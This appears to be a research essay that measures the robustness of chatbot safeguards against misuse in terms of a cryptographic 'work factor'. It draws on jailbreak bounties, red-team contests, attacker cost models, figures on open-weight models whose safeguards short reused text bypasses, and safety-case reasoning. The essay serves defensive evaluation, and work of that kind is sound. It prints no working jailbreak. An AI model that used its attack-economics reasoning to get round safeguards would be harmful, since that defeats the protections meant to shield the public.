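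Gray Swan's newest contest, which opened in October 2026, offers $300,000 in prizes for hiding instructions in web pages and other material that an agent reads. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Kahn says these attacks take more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to attempt them. A falling success rate could therefore partly reflect fewer good attackers.

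Anthropic has run the most relevant tests for a work factor, because it reported how many hours people spent attacking its system. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what users write and what the model replies. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme on a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

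In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no attack that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

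If every hour of testing had the same small chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the results would give these estimates of the average time needed to find one.

| System | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Average hours per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3,000 | 0 | above 1,000 (95 percent confidence) |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | 1 | 780 to 72,000 (90 percent interval) |
| 2026 successor | 1,700 | 0 | above 570 (95 percent confidence) |

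The successor's bound is lower than the prototype's only because people spent less time attacking it. A test that finds no successful attack can't support a work factor much larger than the effort spent on the test.

The assumption behind the table also favours the defender. Participants in the bounty programme averaged about 16 hours each, and those in the demonstration about 11. Many must have tried the same ideas. If finding a universal jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of building on earlier discoveries, 183 people working separately for 16 hours each may never find it. The test would be more demanding if attackers shared their partial results. Such sharing took the attacks on reduced-round Rijndael from six rounds to eight.

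### The tests side by side

| Test | Frozen target? | Public design? | Money for attackers | Partial results | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES contest | Yes, within each round | Yes | None from NIST | Attacks on fewer rounds | 21 months, then open-ended |
| RSA numbers | Yes | Yes | Prizes, now ended | Smaller numbers | Since 1991 |
| Madry's challenges | Yes | Yes, with weights after some months | None | Accuracy under each attack | Since 2017 |
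| RobustBench | Yes | Yes, usually with weights | None | Accuracy under each attack | Since 2020 |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | For the contest | No | About $170,000 | Success rates by agent and task | About four weeks |
| Constitutional Classifiers bounty | For the programme | Method published afterwards | Up to $15,000 | Number of questions answered | Two months |
| Constitutional Classifiers demonstration | For the week | Method, but no weights | $55,000 paid | Number of questions answered | One week |

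The image classifier tests have most of the strengths of the cryptographic ones but measure accuracy instead of work. The language model tests come closer to measuring work, but attackers can't see the full design or return to the same target a year later. Cryptographers aren't especially well paid for attacks either, but breaking a famous cipher earns a researcher a reputation, which jailbreaking last year's chatbot is unlikely to do.

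### What an unclaimed bounty shows

A bounty can make up for some of this, and it also looks like a direct way of putting a price on an attack. If nobody claims $15,000 for a jailbreak, it is tempting to conclude that finding one costs more than $15,000. But an attacker who cares only about money will look for a jailbreak to claim the bounty when

q × (B − V) > w × H,

where B is the bounty, V is what the jailbreak is worth if the attacker keeps it or sells it elsewhere, q is the chance of being the first to submit a valid one, w is the value of an hour of the attacker's time and H is the number of hours needed.

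With B at $15,000, V at zero and w at $100, an attacker who is sure to be first will work for up to 150 hours. If q is a quarter, the limit falls to 37 hours. If a buyer would pay $20,000 for the jailbreak, selling it is worth more than the bounty, so this attacker will never claim the bounty, however easy the jailbreak is to find. An unclaimed bounty therefore gives a minimum work factor only for attackers who would rather have the prize than the jailbreak, and only up to the number of hours the prize would pay for.

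People put in more work than the prize money justifies. The 3,000 hours in Anthropic's programme would work out at $5 an hour if one person had won the full $15,000. Curiosity and reputation evidently account for some of the extra effort, which makes the result stronger evidence than the prize alone would suggest. Even so, a prize can't ensure that anyone will think of the right attack. Microsoft's $50,000 prize for SIKE went unclaimed until the week the whole scheme was broken.

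A developer could learn more by raising the bounty until someone claims it. Stuart Schechter proposed a similar market for ordinary software in *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), which measured quality by the price of a newly reported defect. For a chatbot, the final bounty would be a dollar estimate of P, the work of preparing the first attack. The estimate would be too high if attackers waited for a larger bounty, though competition would discourage them from waiting long.

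### Targets that last a few months

One objection to testing models the way cryptographers test ciphers is that there isn't enough time. Cryptographers have been attacking AES for more than 25 years, and no chatbot will be in use for that long. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

AES users, however, regularly change keys without repeating the analysis, because their confidence is in the cipher's design. Confidence in a safeguard might likewise carry over to new models if developers tested a fixed method of building it on one model after another. The method would include the written rules, the procedure for generating training examples and the size of the filter relative to the model. For each new model, a fresh team would measure the hours needed to cause the same break event, and a second team would retry all the old attacks.

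Suppose the results for five generations were 40, 55, 35, 60 and 45 hours. A claim of around 45 hours for the sixth would be believable even before anyone had tested it. If they were 5, 300, 20, 90 and 2 hours, the method would have no work factor worth stating, and each model would need its own test. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

Constitutional Classifiers are the closest existing case, with two generations and three rounds of testing. But Cunningham and colleagues changed the design because attackers had exploited the earlier filter, which judged replies separately. The new filter judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This change was surely right for users, but it makes the earlier results weaker evidence about the 2026 system. The method may also get weaker without a design change, since a more capable model can decode requests that a small filter can't.

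Developers could also keep a retired system available to researchers, with a standing bounty. Publishing its weights would be risky if the filter covers weapons, because successful attacks would produce dangerous answers. The method Nikolić and colleagues used to measure the jailbreak tax would avoid this risk. A developer could train the same kind of filter to block a harmless subject, such as school mathematics, and publish everything. Attackers could then share their results freely, as people do with ciphers.

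### A suggestion for a reduced-round model

To produce partial results, testers need something weaker than the real system to attack. A filter gives each conversation a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The developer can change this threshold without retraining anything, so it is a little like the number of rounds in a cipher. A developer could offer testers the same frozen filter at several thresholds, each labelled with how often it blocks harmless conversations, though this is a suggestion and not an established practice.

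| Version | Harmless conversations blocked | Calls needed for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Very loose | 1 in 100,000 | 2^8 |
| Loose | 1 in 10,000 | 2^11 |
| As deployed | 1 in 1,000 | none found |
| Strict | 1 in 100 | none found |

In this invented example, each step adds three bits, so a reasonable guess for the deployed version is 2^14 calls. If someone later broke the loose version with 2^9 calls, the developer would know that the estimate was too high before anyone broke the deployed one. The strict version would show how much extra security annoys users. Anthropic's first two tests are weak evidence of such a trade-off, since the prototype that refused too much survived and the more usable version didn't, but the two also differed in other ways.

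The ladder would fail if an attack cut the filter's score to near zero instead of lowering it slightly. A request in a code that the filter can't decode might do this and pass at every threshold, much as the attack on SIKE worked at every parameter size. Testers could check for this by reporting the scores of successful attacks as well as their number. If the attacks on the loose version score just under its threshold, the stricter versions probably do require more work, but if they score near zero, the deployed version is probably already broken.

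## How large a work factor do safeguards against misuse need?

Even if everyone agreed after public testing that a chatbot's safeguards take 45 hours of expert work to break, someone would still have to decide whether that was enough. Cryptographers want ciphers that no attacker will have the resources to break for decades, while a safe only has to resist burglars for minutes. Safeguards against misuse resemble both in some ways.

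### Decades for a cipher

*Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) bases the choice of key length on four things: how long the information has to stay secret, how infeasible an attack should be, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and how quickly attacks improve. The second is hard to quantify, so Lenstra and Verheul used DES as a yardstick. They assumed that DES was good enough for commercial use until 1982, and asked what key length would be as infeasible to break in a later year y as DES was in 1982.

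They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, that attackers' budgets double every ten years, and that nobody finds a better attack than brute force. This gives

key length = 56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits,

or about 0.77 extra bits a year. The formula gives 90 bits for 2026. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that hardware to break such a key in one day would cost at least $841 million, compared with about $40 million for DES in 1982. The price is 21 times as high because they expected attackers to have 21 times as much money.

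The year y is the last year the message must stay secret. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and attack it in 2046 with that year's computers, and the sender can't re-encrypt the recording with a longer key. Keeping a message secret for 20 years therefore takes 106 bits instead of 90.

Official minimums are even higher. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists 112 bits from NIST until 2030 and 128 bits from the French and German security agencies. By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, 128 bits would be enough until 2075. Cryptographers can set keys longer than necessary because the extra bits put almost no burden on users. Attackers mostly bypass the cipher anyway. In Lenstra and Verheul's experience, nearly all failures came from badly designed protocols or weak passwords, not from short keys.

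Chatbot developers can't exceed the work factor they need as easily as cryptographers can. Each extra bit of robustness may require more computation or cause more refusals of harmless requests, so developers need a better idea of how much is enough.

### Minutes for a safe

UL, an American testing organisation, rates safes by how long they resist attack. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the test for the TL-15 rating. Two skilled testers try to open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches, and the safe passes if they can do neither in 15 minutes. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take much longer. For TL-30, the testers get 30 minutes and extra tools, such as power saws. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the testers also have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand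 to see how it works.

A safe's rating is a work factor with a precise break event, a known level of skill and a fixed list of tools. The figures are tiny by cryptographic standards. The toughest class listed by UL (2009) lasts 60 minutes against tools, torches and explosives, which is four times as long as TL-15, or two bits more. Some chatbots have resisted an expert for longer than that. But a short time is enough for a safe, because it only has to hold until an alarm brings the police or a guard.

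The developer of a hosted chatbot can watch for attacks, close accounts and repair weaknesses, so the chatbot is more like a safe than a cipher. A model with public weights is more like an encrypted message that an attacker has recorded, because attackers can work on their own copy for as long as they like, and nobody can detect them or repair the copy.

The comparison with a safe has limits even for a hosted chatbot. A burglar has to be in the building, while someone whose account gets banned can often open another from home. And one person's jailbreak may work for everyone, but opening one safe doesn't open others of the same model.

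### When is a jailbreak worth the trouble?

An attacker who weighs costs and benefits will pursue a jailbreak only if

C < V and C < A,

where C is the expected cost of finding and using the jailbreak, including the risk of getting caught, V is the value of the model's help to the attacker, and A is the cost of the best alternative. If the alternative gives worse help, A includes the value the attacker loses by settling for it.

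Suppose a protected model's help would be worth $20,000 to a criminal. The figures in this example are invented. An unprotected but weaker model would cost $1,000 to run and give help worth $14,000, which is $6,000 less, so A is $1,000 + $6,000 = $7,000. Finding a jailbreak takes 40 hours, which the criminal values at $100 each, and model calls and lost accounts cost another $750, so C is $4,750. Because C is less than A, the criminal chooses the jailbreak.

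The criminal will switch to the weaker model if the developer raises C above $7,000, which is an increase of less than 50%, or 0.6 bits. Raising C further has no effect on this criminal, who still gets help worth $14,000 from the weaker model. If no alternative existed, the developer would need to raise C above $20,000, or by 2.1 bits, to make the criminal do without AI.

Other attackers need a very different deterrent. Some also have a limited budget, so they can't carry out an attack that costs more than that, however much it would be worth to them. The figures below are again invented, except for the small group's budget, which is the upper limit that one study of misuse sets for a "novice" attacker.

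| Attacker | Value of the help | Cost of the best alternative | Budget | A jailbreak has to cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | $20 | $5 | $100 | $5 |
| Criminal | $20,000 | $7,000 | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| Small group planning an attack | $500,000 | $200,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| State | $1 billion | $5 million | $1 billion | $5 million |

The range from the curious user to the state is about 20 bits. A cipher's designer could cover it by adding 20 bits to the key, but it is a lot for a chatbot, since the largest improvement the UK AI Security Institute reported between two systems was a little over 5 bits. A developer whose safeguards cost $10,000 to break would need another 9 bits to deter this state, which could hire its own scientists instead of breaking the safeguards. Developers may do better to try to deter the first three attackers and leave states to other defences,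 such as intelligence agencies and export controls.

### What else could an attacker use?

The easiest alternative is often another company's chatbot, since FAR.AI's random search broke some leading models cheaply but failed to break others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that an attacker refused by one model will try several others, so public safety depends heavily on the least robust of the capable models. A would be higher for an attacker who first had to build tools like FAR.AI's.

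Newer commercial models differ too. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of success with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. That is a difference of two bits, which might be enough to decide which model an attacker uses.

Models with public weights are a more lasting problem. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Developers may have had better private models by then, but attackers couldn't use them.

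The gap is wider for hacking. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may be smaller now. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025.

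Safeguards on these models add little to the effort of misusing them. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests made directly, but with up to 99.4 percent when they reused one short piece of text. Running an open-weight model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though some models got further than others.

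For some crimes, the weaker models are already good enough. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. Someone who wants such attacks has little reason to spend $5,000 jailbreaking a better model.

An attacker's remaining alternatives to a model are search engines and human experts. Refusing to repeat a fact that anyone can easily find with a web search protects nobody. But a search engine can't diagnose a failed experiment. Experts can, but they charge for their time and may report the attacker to the police. The UK AI Security Institute also reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting and open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. An amateur may therefore have no good substitute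 for a leading model, while a state already employs experts.

### Why protect one model if others are open?

Safeguards on the best model are still useful if its help is much better than the alternatives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking in a joint British and American government evaluation. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop the testers, but an attacker who had to use it instead of a leading model would have been less capable.

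The delay also gives other people time to prepare. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as a window in which defenders can use the strongest systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A safeguard therefore needs a much shorter life span than a cipher. If open-weight models catch up after seven months, safeguards on today's abilities provide most of their benefit within that time. Lenstra and Verheul's formula adds 16 bits for 20 years of secrecy but less than half a bit for seven months.

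Trying one model after another also takes effort. FAR.AI describes a race in which the attacker may give up, find a weak model, or be noticed. As more developers adopt good safeguards, the attacker becomes more likely to give up or be noticed. But when only one weak model remains, its developer largely determines A for everyone.

### How the cost changes after release

Bans add to the work of an attack if accounts are hard to replace. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks users' identities, suspends and then bans those who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. Banning testers during an evaluation would waste their time, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and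 the developer adds that time to the testers' total for each ban.

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak after 30 hours of work and 12 bans, and each new account takes five hours to get. The bans triple the total to 90 hours, which adds 1.6 bits. If new accounts took five minutes each, the bans would add only one hour.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly matters most against long projects. If a jailbreak takes 45 hours to find and works for a week before the developer fixes it, an attacker who needs the model for ten weeks has to find ten jailbreaks. That takes 450 hours, which adds 3.3 bits to the work factor, if the later jailbreaks are as hard to find as the first. They may be easier, and OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 didn't keep the UK AI Security Institute's testers out for long.

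The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its filters every 24 hours on jailbreaks it has detected or people have reported. Real developers depend partly on reports from outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix jailbreaks they know about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. Developers who receive many reports also have to decide what to fix first. Ferreira (2026) writes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the abilities they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

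Publishing a jailbreak can remove most of the work factor at once. If finding a jailbreak costs $10,000 and using it costs $10, the first attacker pays $10,010. Once the jailbreak is on a public website, everyone else pays $10, a drop of about ten bits that lasts until the developer blocks the jailbreak. For open-weight models, the drop is permanent. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that an older public jailbreak worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and warns that people with little skill can reuse such a jailbreak indefinitely.

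A market for jailbreaks would have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If 100 people want the same jailbreak, a seller can recover the $10,000 by charging each of them $100. No single buyer needs to value the model's help at $10,000, so a work factor high enough to deter each attacker acting alone may not deter someone who sells to all of them. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper responds by paying for reported jailbreaks and by buying jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

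### From hours to risk

A developer can present all this as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model isn't capable enough to give dangerous help. Once the model is capable enough, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that the safeguards will prevent that help from reaching attackers.

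Developers define this point in their frameworks. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were about to reach its "high" risk threshold, and Anthropic turned on the protections it calls ASL-3. Such thresholds are based on what a model can do. A developer whose model reaches one needs strong safeguards, but the threshold doesn't specify how many hours of attack those safeguards should withstand.

Clymer and colleagues show how to translate hours into a judgement about risk. They follow the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards. The developer first states the requirement, including the type of attacker and the route to harm, and then describes the safeguards. The third and fourth steps cover testing, and in the fifth the developer assembles the evidence in a safety case.

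In the example, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of requests that the novice would need to make. Testers who are more skilled than the novice try to get answers. The developer records how many useful answers each tester has obtained after each hour of work, which gives a curve for each tester rather than a single time.

The developer then uses the curves to estimate how far the safeguards slow an attacker down. If p(t) is the chance that an attack succeeds after the attacker has worked on it for time t, then

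p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q),

where r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r answers past the safeguards. In other words, the attacker ends up with the same answers and the same chance of success, but later. Some attackers will give up before then.

The expected harm in a year is

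a × D × (average of p(t) over the times that attackers are willing to spend),

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The developer calculates this with the protected model and with no model at all, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

Suppose the safeguards double the time an attack takes, so that an attacker needs 100 days to do what would take 50 days with an unprotected model. The numbers in the table are invented.

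| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no model | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 days | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 200 days | 20% | 2% | 10% | 4% |

With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.06 with no model, 0.37 with the unprotected model and 0.12 with the protected one. The safeguards remove about four-fifths of the added risk, although they only double the time an attacker needs, which is one bit of work factor. A small work factor can be worthwhile when attackers have limited patience and their chance of success rises steeply with time.

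Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Large attacks take novices weeks or months, so in the simulation the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level. A developer that promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be in time. The same reasoning applies to a safe, which only has to resist for the minutes before a guard arrives. This reasoning doesn't work for attacks that take only a few days or a few answers, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

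### Nobody knows how many attackers there are

A developer has to guess most of these numbers. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who would attempt a large attack, and even less is known about how many months they would persist. Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally better than having no model. They suggest cautious estimates where the evidence is poor, but warn that if every estimate is too cautious, the model will produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

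Some conclusions depend less on the guesses than others. In the example above, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk but doesn't change the share of it that the safeguards remove. That share is 89 percent if every attacker would spend 50 days and 75 percent if every attacker would spend 200, but the added risk with safeguards is 20 times as high in the second case. A developer can therefore have some confidence that one set of safeguards is better than another, but little idea whether either keeps the risk below a fixed limit.

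Lenstra and Verheul had a similar problem, since they didn't know who would attack a commercial cipher or how much its secrets were worth. They avoided it by comparing new keys with the security DES offered in 1982. Chatbot developers could likewise compare a jailbreak with the attacker's best alternative, because they can't measure a stranger's motives but can test other models and measure what using them costs. This target would rise whenever other developers improved their safeguards and fall whenever someone released a more capable open-weight model. But it would be a poor target if every developer relied on it, because a group of equally weak models would all meet it.
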